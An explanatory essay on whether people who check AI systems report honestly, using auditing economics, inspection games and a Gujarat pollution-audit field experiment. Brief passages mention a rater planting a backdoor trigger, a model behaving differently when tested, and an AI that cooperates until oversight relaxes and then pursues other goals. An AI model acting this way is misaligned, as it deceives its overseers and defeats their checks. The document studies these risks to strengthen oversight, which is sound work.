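# How honest are auditors and security professionals, and what does that mean for human oversight of AI?

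## How oversight of AI comes to depend on honest people

Human oversight of AI means having people who can check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. AI developers practise a form of it when their staff test a new model before release, or when they let an outside organisation test it. The details vary, but at some point a person examines the system, learns something about it and has to tell somebody else.

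Researchers who study human oversight of AI mostly ask whether the people doing it are skilled enough, and less often whether they will tell the truth. There is little direct evidence about the honesty of people who evaluate AI. But financial auditors have inspected companies since the nineteenth century, security testers have done comparable work for decades, and researchers have studied how truthfully people in such jobs report what they find.

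### The path of one finding

Suppose a tester at an AI developer discovers that an unreleased model can break into a well-defended company network without help. She is an evaluator, someone who tests or reviews an AI system and reports the result. She is also a red-teamer, because she attacks the system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Her discovery has to pass through a sequence of people and systems, called the oversight chain, before anyone can act on it.

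The tester first has to write down the result. Suppose the model broke into the test network on two of twenty attempts. She can record a successful break-in, record a 10% success rate and call it unreliable, or decide that a bug in the network explains both successes and leave them out. Any of these might be the honest reading, so it is hard for outsiders to police how she records the result.

Her team lead reads everyone's notes, including hers, and writes a summary for the executives who decide on the release. A summary is meant to leave most things out. A lead with a launch date to meet can ask for a rerun under different settings and report only that result, or move the break-in to an appendix.

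The developer then publishes a safety report with the model, and lawyers, communications staff and executives also have a say in its wording. Readers have little to check the report against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

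An outside assessor with enough access could catch the omission. But according to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers who give more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. The assessor also chooses how to word its report.

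The last person in the chain is a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted version of the audit report and give the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. An official who sees only the summary depends on whoever wrote it, and one who gets the full text still has to judge that the break-in matters and tell a superior who may not want to hear it.

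An assessor who runs her own tests on the model may rediscover a capability the developer found, which gives the finding a second route to the people overseeing the model. An assessor who only reads the developer's report is one more person who could fail to pass the finding on.

### Three ways a person can fail

A person in the chain of oversight can fail because they cannot see a fault, do not look for it, or see it and do not report it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes all three failures in its survey of this method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. As evidence that people cannot always see faults, it cites an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. Raters who are paid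 a fixed sum per example have a reason not to look carefully, and some hand the rating to a chatbot. A malicious rater could plant a hidden trigger in the model by knowingly rewarding harmful behaviour every time a certain phrase comes up.

Casper and colleagues also class each problem as tractable, if better practice could deal with it within the same training method, or fundamental, if it could not. They class the inability to judge hard tasks as fundamental, and carelessness and malice as tractable, although they add that nobody yet knows how feasible malicious sabotage is. The dishonest rater they describe is an attacker. Their examples don't include an ordinary employee who knows the answer but finds it awkward, although such employees are more familiar in the other professions than attackers are.

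In practice, these failures can be hard to separate. An auditor who signs off on a test he never ran has both failed to look and lied, which accountants call premature or false sign-off. Someone who suspects bad news can also avoid looking, and then has no findings to lie about. Misreporting means knowingly giving a false or misleading account, or knowingly staying silent when a report is owed. It does not include honest mistakes, however damaging.

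Accounting research has a compact way of putting this. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote the definition and criticise the theory around it. In symbols:

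audit quality = P(finds the fault) × P(reports the fault, given that she found it)

A hypothetical example shows why the second factor, how much an auditor reports, deserves attention. If she finds 90% of faults and reports half of those, her readers learn of 45%. A perfect detection tool would raise that to only 50%, while reporting everything she finds with her existing tools would raise it to 90%.

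The phrase "as the market assesses it" matters in the definition because investors observe neither factor. A clean report looks the same to them whether the company had no fault, the auditor missed one or the auditor found one and kept quiet, so they have to rely on reputation and guesswork. DeAngelo explained differences in quality by what an auditor stands to lose if caught cheating. Simunic and Stein objected that the connection between this loss and the chance of discovering a breach was very vague. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the other half of DeAngelo's argument, because a possible loss bears directly on whether an auditor reports what she already knows.

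This second factor matters most in what follows. In an oversight chain, it is a product of probabilities, because several people must each pass the finding on. If three people in a row each do so nine times out of ten, the finding gets through 73% of the time. That figure assumes they decide independently, and people who share a boss and a launch date probably do not.

### The human judge in scalable oversight

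Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. It has worked almost entirely on the first factor. Its best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual framing as a powerful "untrusted" model and a weaker "trusted" judge.

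Recchia and colleagues' own experiments illustrate what researchers worry about in that judge. They gave 192 online participants hard questions, which GPT-4 got right 75% of the time, and let them talk to the model before answering. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in those answers even when they were false. The first study also varied participants' pay, but the bonus was for good answers, so nobody stood to gain from giving a bad one.

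The formal models also assume that people are honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a protocol that represents human judgement as a stochastic oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1 with some probability and answers each query independently of the last. To settle a dispute, the verifier queries the oracle many times and averages the answers. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't correct a consistent bias, which a judge with something to gain would have. The paper models a concealed aim for the AI debater but not for the verifier. The debater's payoff is Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success at the official task, Ψ is success at the concealed aim, and λ is the weight the debater puts on the concealed aim.

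Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, likewise measure how far a protocol rewards an AI system for telling the truth. If a judge gives a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer 0.6, the truthful one has an advantage of log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The calculation assumes that the judge believes the probabilities it states. The judge in their trial run was a small language model, so the trial did not test whether career interests might lead a human judge to misstate them.

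Other papers give the judge more faults, but of the same type. In the protocol of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a cheap screening agent flags suspicious answers, and a judge, possibly human, reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. The paper models the judge's mistakes as error rates. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) disputes the assumption that one person can judge each piece of a problem clearly and correctly, arguing that experts will disagree about the hard pieces. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes that AI debaters might block questions on which they expect people to be biased. It comes closest to addressing human honesty when it says that a safety argument of this kind needs evidence that the developer will follow its own deployment rules, for instance through regular outside verification.

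This is a sensible way to divide the work, because if a well-meaning judge cannot supervise a stronger system, it hardly matters whether a corrupt one could. But a proof that a judge can reach the right verdict is no evidence that the verdict will get to a regulator.

A few researchers treat motive as a separate condition for effective oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only with four things: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over his own actions, and "fitting intentions", which means that he wants to reduce the risk. The first three make him morally responsible, so he can bear full responsibility and still be useless as a safeguard because he does not care to act. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) uses these conditions to analyze how an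 attacker might defeat oversight, and notes that a threat from another person can take away an overseer's self-control and that poor working conditions can reduce his motivation. Both papers are conceptual, and they explain the role of honesty in oversight without estimating how often it fails.

### Auditors, security testers and their codes

An auditor checks another party's claims against a standard and issues a report that others rely on. In a financial audit, the claims are a company's accounts, and the readers are investors and lenders. A security tester, often called a penetration tester, tries to break into a client's computer systems with the client's permission and writes up what worked. Compliance assessors compare a company's security controls with a list of criteria, and the company shows the resulting report to its customers.

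In all of these trades the party under inspection normally chooses and pays its inspector, a client-pays arrangement. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that audit firms "are not independent" because the company that hires the auditor can also fire it. POGO is an advocate, and its summary omits that at companies listed in the United States a committee of the board, rather than management, picks the auditor. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that members of such committees gave a great deal of weight to the accuracy of an auditor's opinion, and statistically the same weight to how well the auditor communicates with management and the committee. Good communication is not the same as deference, but an auditor who wants the job has to offer more than accurate opinions.

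Both professions have written down what they expect. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) publishes a code that professional bodies around the world adopt or build on. It requires accountants to be "straightforward and honest in all professional and business relationships". They must not knowingly be associated with information they believe is materially false, provided recklessly, or misleading because it omits something required. An accountant who later discovers such an association must take steps to end it. According to ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, a 2022 revision added that integrity includes the strength of character to act appropriately under pressure, even when doing so has adverse personal consequences. The code also lists influences that might distort an accountant's judgement, including self-interest, long familiarity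 with a client, and intimidation. Unlike debate protocols, it is designed for judges who have something to lose.

The same code restricts whom the accountant may tell. Even after the engagement ends, he may disclose a client's confidential information only if he has a legal or professional duty or right to do so, or if the client or someone else with the authority permits it. An auditor who finds a problem may therefore be complying fully with the code if he reports it properly to the client and doesn't tell the press, though he breaks the code if he hides the problem by issuing a clean report. Separate provisions cover suspected law-breaking.

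Security staff have no single equivalent. One prominent example is the *Code of Ethics* of ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals. It has four short canons: protect society and the infrastructure, act honourably and honestly, serve one's principals diligently and competently, and advance and protect the profession. Certification requires adherence to the code. Members who see another member break it must use the complaints procedure, and staying silent may be a breach. ISC2's newer *Code of Professional Conduct* adds practical guidance. These rules bind only ISC2's members and associates, and a person can work as a penetration tester without being either. The canons are also very general, so a tester whose client wants a "critical" finding downgraded to "medium" has to work out for himself what honesty requires.

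The written norm can differ from the norm in practice, meaning what people in the job do when a finding is unwelcome and what they expect of their colleagues. Under the accountants' code, members are expected to stand their ground and to challenge others when circumstances warrant it. But in a survey cited in a briefing note by IESBA (2026), 68% of chief financial officers and senior finance leaders did not feel confident about always speaking up when they disagreed with the consensus, and 70% were not confident about strongly challenging the executive team on important issues. These respondents are finance staff inside companies, not outside auditors, and lacking confidence about speaking up is not the same as lying.

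### How far the comparison goes

AI evaluators resemble these professionals in the ways that matter most for honesty. Both examine things that readers of their reports cannot, and much of the material is confidential. Bad news hurts the party that granted access, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether the specialist missed a fault or hid it. Brundage and colleagues also draw this parallel, observing that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and penetration testers under controlled terms. They want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

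Such a body is still only a proposal, which points to a large difference between auditing AI and auditing accounts. Financial auditors who misreport risk losing their licence, being fined and being sued, and inspectors can check their files against detailed standards. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for outside assessment of AI "nascent". Where no rule sets how many successes in twenty attempts count as a dangerous capability, an evaluator can easily defend a softened finding as a judgement call, and investigators would struggle to prove otherwise.

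Another difference is that accounts describe a year that is over, whereas an AI system can change within days or weeks of a test. An evaluator can therefore have a good reason to drop a finding as out of date, but one who simply wants to drop it can give the same reason. Unlike a ledger, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

AI red-teamers may have less reason than financial auditors to hide a fault. Auditors rarely become famous for what they find, while red-teamers, like security testers, win respect by breaking systems, and some took up the work because they worry about AI. But red-teamers may have more reason to exaggerate a fault, and a study of auditors who please their clients would not detect that kind of misreporting.

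## Why an inspector might misreport

Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that people decide whether to be dishonest by weighing what they would gain against what they would risk. Gary Becker set out this approach in a 1968 paper on crime. In 1974 he and George Stigler applied it to enforcers, who can take bribes or look away, and proposed rewarding them well enough that corruption would not be worth it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* builds its model of AI auditors on these ideas. The approach is a crude account of why people lie, but it can be used to work out how much checking is enough.

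### When misreporting pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a client's accounts. If she reports it, the client will replace her. If she issues a clean report she keeps the client, but someone may later discover what she did. Let G be her gain from lying, p the probability that someone detects the lie, and F the penalty that follows. Let c be the personal cost of lying, meaning what it costs her even if nobody ever finds out, such as a bad conscience. Misreporting pays when

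G > p × F + c

In an invented example, an auditor who lies gains $100,000 in future fees (after the cost of doing the work), faces a $400,000 penalty if caught, and bears a personal cost of $20,000 in conscience. At a 15% chance of detection, her average penalty is $60,000, so lying leaves her $20,000 ahead. At 25%, she would be $20,000 behind. The break-even point is (100,000 − 20,000) / 400,000, or 20%. Back-checks, in which someone independently repeats a measurement the auditor has already reported, therefore deter her only if they have more than a 20% chance of exposing a lie.

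An auditor with no conscience would need a 25% chance of detection to report honestly, while one whose conscience is worth $100,000 would need no checking. Outsiders cannot observe c, so whoever sets the rate of back-checks has to decide how unscrupulous an auditor to plan for. With these numbers, planning for an auditor with no conscience costs little.

The chance of detecting a false report depends on how many reports someone rechecks and how often a recheck exposes a false one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. Her chance of catching any given deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, and it rises to 69% over three yearly audits. Back-checkers who repeat 40% of an auditor's measurements with the same skill would also have a 32%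 chance of catching a given false one, which is above the 20% needed to deter lying in the example. If they repeat only a fifth of the measurements, the chance falls to 16%, and the auditor in the example would lie.

They also have to show that she lied, because a different result on a back-check may only reflect an honest mistake. If investigators can prove intent in half of the cases, the 32% drops to 16% again. The proportion could well be lower in AI evaluation, where standards are still unsettled. The three-year figure may not help much either, because it assumes that the same fault will still be there next year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

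*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends focusing more on raising the chance of detection than on raising the fine. In the formula the two are interchangeable, so a penalty of $800,000 would halve the break-even point to 10%. But in practice evaluators can't lose more money than they have, which limits how large a penalty can be.

In some cases a liar who is caught also loses the gain, for instance when the client has to hire a new auditor. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI agents that must justify their proposals to an auditor, models the problem this way. A caught liar then both pays the penalty and loses the gain, so the break-even point in the example falls to 80,000 / 500,000, or 16%. (The paper prints its final condition with the signs of the cost terms reversed, but the version used here follows from its payoffs.) The paper argues that partial,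 random checking can be enough if the checker also rejects claims it cannot verify. Researchers have tested whether pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, respond to such changes in incentives.

### Future fees and reputation

An auditor can gain from lying to keep a client, even in a competitive market where it could find others. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) attributes this to the cost of changing auditors. A new auditor has to spend time learning the client's business, and the client has to spend time helping. The current auditor has already done this, so it can charge more than the yearly work costs and still keep the client. A client who threatens to leave puts these future profits at risk, and the larger they are, the less independent the auditor is.

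DeAngelo also countered that an auditor earns such profits from its other clients too, and may lose them if someone exposes its misreporting. Suppose each client is worth $100,000 to an audit firm and all the others would leave after a scandal. A firm with five clients then risks $400,000 to keep $100,000, as in the example above, so misreporting doesn't pay if the chance of detection is at least 20%. A firm with 50 clients risks $4.9 million, and a 2% chance is enough. On this reasoning, larger audit firms should report more truthfully, even if their staff are no more skilled or scrupulous.

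This depends on the clients being of similar size. If one client supplies $400,000 of a firm's $500,000 in expected profits, the firm has only $100,000 from other clients to lose, so even certain detection would not deter it. Deterrence therefore depends on the client's share of the auditor's income as well as the size of the firm. A partner in a very large firm may be in the same position if most of her career depends on one account.

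*Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether local audit offices are more lenient with larger clients, since one client can be important to an office even if it matters little to the whole firm. It found the opposite. Among companies that might be in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, which is an auditor's warning that a company may not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the non-cash items in a company's accounts that give managers room to adjust earnings. The paper attributes both results to auditors protecting their reputations. Large clients also attract more attention when they fail, so the risk of covering for a client may grow faster with its size than the fees do. These results are averages, however, so some offices may still have given in to large clients.

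Reputation deters an auditor from lying only if its other clients would leave one that had lied, and some clients may prefer a lenient auditor. Investors who distrust an auditor can penalize its clients, for instance by charging them more for capital. Readers of a report on an AI model often have no similar way to penalize the developer that commissioned it.

AI evaluators probably resemble the small firm more than the large one. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an organisation that specialises in testing those models has few possible clients. With four clients of equal value, the example requires a 27% chance of detection. Even an evaluator that charges nothing may depend on a developer for access to unreleased models, and can lose that access just as a paid evaluator can lose a fee.

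### Deals between the inspector and the inspected

In DeAngelo's argument the auditor fears losing something she already has, but the inspected party can also offer her something new. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels: an owner, a supervisor who observes the work, and a worker who does it. The paper gives auditors as an example of supervisors.

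In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many were faulty. If the owner can observe every payment, he can pay the engineer a flat wage. She then has no reason to lie, and he can use her report to set the worker's pay.

Now suppose that the worker and the engineer can pay each other without the owner knowing. In this invented example, the worker loses $1,000 for each faulty part the engineer reports. He can offer her $400 to leave one out, which leaves her $400 better off and him $600 better off. The owner might respond by paying the engineer a bounty of $500 for each fault she reports, but the worker can then offer her $700 and still gain. If the owner raises the bounty to $1,200, the pair make $200 more by reporting a fault than by hiding it, so they have a reason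 to produce faulty parts and share the money. At exactly $1,000, they have no joint interest in the number of faults, and the worker has no reason to be careful. The owner cannot set a bounty that produces both an honest report and a careful worker, so the engineer is useless as a supervisor here and the owner would do better not to hire one.

Tirole says this result is extreme. If the owner can later observe something that depends on the true quality of the parts, he can tie the supervisor's pay to it, and she again has a reason to be strict. A back-check on an auditor serves the same purpose. Incidents after an AI model's release could too, but they come late, and a dangerous capability that nobody misuses would produce none.

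Tirole expects that the hidden rewards for misreporting mostly don't involve money. As evidence he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers struggled to get information from them about the shop floor. In many cases common sense, and even the general interest, led supervisors to falsify information so that the people under them could show adequate results. The supervisors worked with these people every day, as a red-teamer inside an AI developer works with the engineers whose model she is testing.

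Tirole infers that long relationships have a drawback, because they give people time to repay each other's favours. He suggests that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants, move civil servants between posts, and limit supervisors' discretion with impersonal rules. But an outsider who has just arrived knows less about what she is inspecting. This could be a serious problem for AI evaluation, where much of the skill lies in knowing how a particular system behaves.

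The parties can also strike their deal before the inspector has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers a worker who pays the supervisor not to monitor him. In its model, the owner can ignore this possibility when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. A long and expensive test of an AI model doesn't meet that condition. Such a deal is also harder to prove afterwards, because an inspector who never looked has no suppressed finding in her files. Investigators would have to show that she didn't do the work, as they do with false sign-off.

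### Who inspects the inspector

A back-checker can also take a bribe or fear for her job, so somebody has to check her too. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) wrote that a second level of guardians needs a third, and so on without end, and that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

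Hurwicz argues that the sequence can end. Some people will enforce a rule because they believe in it, and if they also have power or standing, they can discipline the guardians below them. He calls these people intervenors and thinks they exist, though they may be rare. In a democracy, voters can act as the highest guardians, because they can remove an official who tolerates corruption and are the people the law protects. Guardians can also watch each other in a circle, with guardian 2 watching guardian 1, guardian 3 watching guardian 2, and guardian 1 watching guardian 3.

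Hurwicz's most useful example relies only on self-interest. The staff of an agency were taking bribes and passing a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. The arrests advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz doesn't name the agency, and he presents the case only to illustrate that self-interest can sometimes end the regress.

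The circle of guards is the least convincing of these answers. Hurwicz says it works if watching people makes them truthful, but that is the point in dispute. Three guards could agree to split the treasure, just as Tirole's supervisor and worker could collude. The sting worked because the officials gained more from exposing the scheme than from joining it. So an inspector at the end of a chain need not be more honest than the others, as long as she has something to gain from exposing them.

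Voters are a weaker safeguard in AI oversight than in Hurwicz's account, because they can only punish what they hear about, and many findings about AI systems are confidential. Hurwicz also concedes that a person who normally obeys the law may see no advantage in doing so when everyone around her is breaking it. An evaluator whose colleagues all soften their findings is in that position. If she reports accurately, the model she evaluated will look worse than theirs, and she may appear to have made a mistake.

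### Why checking weakens

In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection is fixed. In practice, someone decides how often to check, and checking takes money and time. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms-control agreements. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, surveys later applications, including auditing and environmental surveillance.

Suppose an inspector gains 10 points for each violation she catches and loses 1 point for each inspection. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above 10%. If the inspected party behaves well 95% of the time, an inspection gains her half a point on average and loses her one, so she stops. Violations are then safe and become more common, until inspecting is worthwhile again. The situation is stable only when both sides act at random. The inspected party violates the rule 10% of the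 time, and the inspector checks just often enough that violating gains the other side nothing on average.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* applies this game to two AI systems, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to have them reviewed. The balance point is:

chance that the solver behaves = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

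chance of an audit = solver's gain from misbehaving / difference between its rewards for a good and a bad verdict

If the auditor's reward is 10, and it loses 1 by auditing and nothing extra for false alarms, the solver behaves 90% of the time. If the solver gains 2 by misbehaving and loses 10 from a bad verdict, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the penalty for a bad verdict to 20 cuts the rate of checking to 10%, but the solver still behaves 90% of the time, so the harsher penalty saves the auditor some work without making anyone more honest. The political scientist George Tsebelis published this result around 1990, and it is now known as the paradox of penalties.

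In the laboratory experiments that the paper cites, heavier punishment made inspectors check less, but it also reduced violations more than the theory predicts. These results suggest that penalties do deter violations, but that some of their effect can be lost because inspectors check less.

The paper's experiment trained a small coding model in two roles: a solver that could write a program or decline, and an auditor that could write a test meant to expose a bug. Under fixed rewards, about 60% of all the solver's responses were still wrong programs at the end of training. When a controller kept changing the rewards, the share fell from 62% to 29%. The comparison favors adjusting incentives as the players adapt, but it rests on one training run for each method. Much of the improvement also came from the solver learning to decline hard problems, while the auditor caught fewer bugs than before.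 The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how to keep an auditor vigilant, and even less about human auditors, who have reputations and careers.

Someone can also deliberately exploit an inspector's relaxation. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as a decision to monitor a partner less, because monitoring takes resources. One strategy in the model is to cooperate until the partner stops checking and then cheat. The paper compares this to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once its developer relaxes oversight. A human evaluator could likewise file accurate reports only while someone rechecks them, although people probably more often let their standards slip without planning to.

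One remedy is to fix the rate of checking in advance and keep to it however reliable the inspected party seems. The chance of detection then no longer falls when penalties rise, so heavier penalties deter again. But a rule can more easily require an inspection than ensure that the inspector is attentive. Indian data-protection rules require some large holders of personal data to have an independent audit every year, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the yearly schedule matters less than how likely each audit is to detect a fault.

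According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a 2012 paper by the economist David Rahman proposed that an organisation can keep an inspector honest by occasionally arranging a violation and seeing whether she reports it. This also gives her something to find when everyone she inspects is behaving well, so she has a reason to keep looking. It works only if she can't tell planted faults from real ones. It may also fail if she can guess which is which and the developer would punish her only for reporting real ones.

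### What gets through a chain

These pressures compound when a finding has to pass through several people. If an evaluator finds a given fault with probability 0.8 and reports the faults they find with probability 0.6, 48% of faults are reported. The table compares this with other arrangements. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI evaluators.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Faults that surface |
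|---|---|---|
| One evaluator who reports directly | 0.8 × 0.6 | 48% |
| Two evaluators who work and decide independently | 1 − (1 − 0.48)² | 73% |
| Two evaluators whom the same pressure silences together | (1 − 0.2²) × 0.6 | 58% |
| One evaluator whose report goes through two managers, each passing on 80% | 0.48 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 31% |
| Two independent evaluators whose reports go through the same two managers | 0.73 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 47% |

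A second evaluator raises the share of faults reported by 25 percentage points if she is independent of the first, but by only 10 if both are under the same pressure. In the second case the pair still find 96% of faults between them, but any pressure that keeps one from reporting, such as a launch date or a shared client, also stops the other. If they also overlook the same faults, as AI auditors built on similar models may, the second evaluator doesn't increase the share reported.

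The managers reduce reporting more than their 80% suggests. Two independent evaluators reporting through two managers surface slightly fewer faults than one evaluator reporting directly. Even a perfect testing tool would raise the single evaluator's 31% to only 38%.

The table treats the 0.6 as fixed, but the deterrence condition implies that it would change with the arrangement. An evaluator who hides a fault while a colleague independently tests the same model runs a 48% risk that the colleague will find and report it. Even if investigators could prove intent in only half of those cases, her risk would be 24%, above the 20% at which lying stopped being worthwhile in the auditor example. A second evaluator could therefore make the first more honest, as well as catch faults she misses. This effect disappears if the same pressure silences both or they agree to keep quiet.

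An evaluator also has more reason to hide a serious fault than a minor one. A minor fault has little effect on the developer, so she gains little by hiding it, but reporting a fault that would delay a major release puts her contract or her job at risk. If she reports 90% of minor faults and 30% of serious ones, and the two kinds are equally common, her overall reporting rate is 60%, twice her rate for serious faults.

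## A field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

The reporting rates in the last table are invented. Real ones are hard to get because someone who doesn't share the auditor's incentives has to measure the same thing again soon afterwards. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, collected such repeat measurements in Gujarat, India, where private firms audit factories for pollution. For two years they changed the way about half of the factories in their sample got their auditors, and they compared auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

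### How plants bought their audits

The audits began with a lawsuit, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring the most polluting plants to have outside audits, on top of inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

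Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the board. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. The board also punished polluters when it had evidence against them. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants in the study had their utilities cut off at least once.

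But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The board distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Dyestuff manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the board wasn't following them up. The judges refused and, TaxGuru reported, ordered the board to use the data.

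### Readings just below the limit

To test the accuracy of these audits, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from independent engineering colleges to back-check a sample of plants under the old system. The back-checkers arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. The auditors did not know that anyone might recheck these plants, and the results did not affect their pay.

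The clearest results are for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but back-checkers found that only 41% were. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checkers' readings.

Two innocent explanations for the bunching don't fit the back-checkers' readings. If plants had cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet, those readings would have bunched too. Plants could also have cleaned up for the auditors, who scheduled their visits in advance, but not for the back-checkers. This is harder to rule out, but advance notice probably explains little of the gap, because auditors under the new system also scheduled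 their visits and their reports were much closer to the back-checks.

Back-checkers also found more plants with very low readings than the auditors reported. An auditor who measured such a reading would have had no reason to hide it from the board. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to take a sample. If so, many of these reports were false sign-offs, and some auditors did not know whether the plant they were covering for was over the limit.

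Across eight air and water pollutants, back-checkers found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while auditors reported 85% within them. Auditors therefore disclosed at most 35% of violations, and at most 12% of particulate violations, since some of the violations they reported may not have been real. These rates combine both factors in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, finding violations and reporting them, because an auditor who never took a sample could not have found a violation to report.

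### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

First, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor that it had to use, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

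They also paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, almost twice the usual price. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the work properly.

The engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings at these plants, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the first year the researchers set no penalty for inaccuracy, although auditors might have expected to lose work if their readings were consistently too low.

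In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. They scored each auditor on the average difference between its readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000. In terms of the deterrence condition, random assignment and fixed fees reduced the gain from lying, while back-checks and accuracy pay raised the chance of detection and the penalty for being caught.

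### What changed in the reports

The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year. The percentages are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates, and the gaps are calculated before rounding.

| Pollutants and system | Within the limit, according to back-checkers | Within the limit, according to auditors | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, old system | 56% | 85% | 29 |
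| All, new system | 62% | 67% | 5 |
| Water, old system | 54% | 81% | 27 |
| Water, new system | 55% | 65% | 11 |
| Air, old system | 59% | 90% | 31 |
| Air, new system | 73% | 70% | −3 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors under the new system reported up to 86% of violations, compared with at most 35% under the old one. The gap disappeared for air pollutants and shrank by about 60% for water pollutants. Some auditors were probably still inventing readings, since 39% of their particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checkers'.

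These figures cover only plants that filed an audit report. About 30% of plants in each group did not file, even though the board could close them for failing to, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data so that the plants that filed resembled the whole sample, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by 19 percentage points instead of 23. The reweighting can adjust only for characteristics that the researchers could observe.

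### The same firms under both systems

The new arrangement might have attracted more honest auditors without changing how anyone behaved. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Nine of the 42 firms did so in 2009, and 15 of the 34 did so in 2010.

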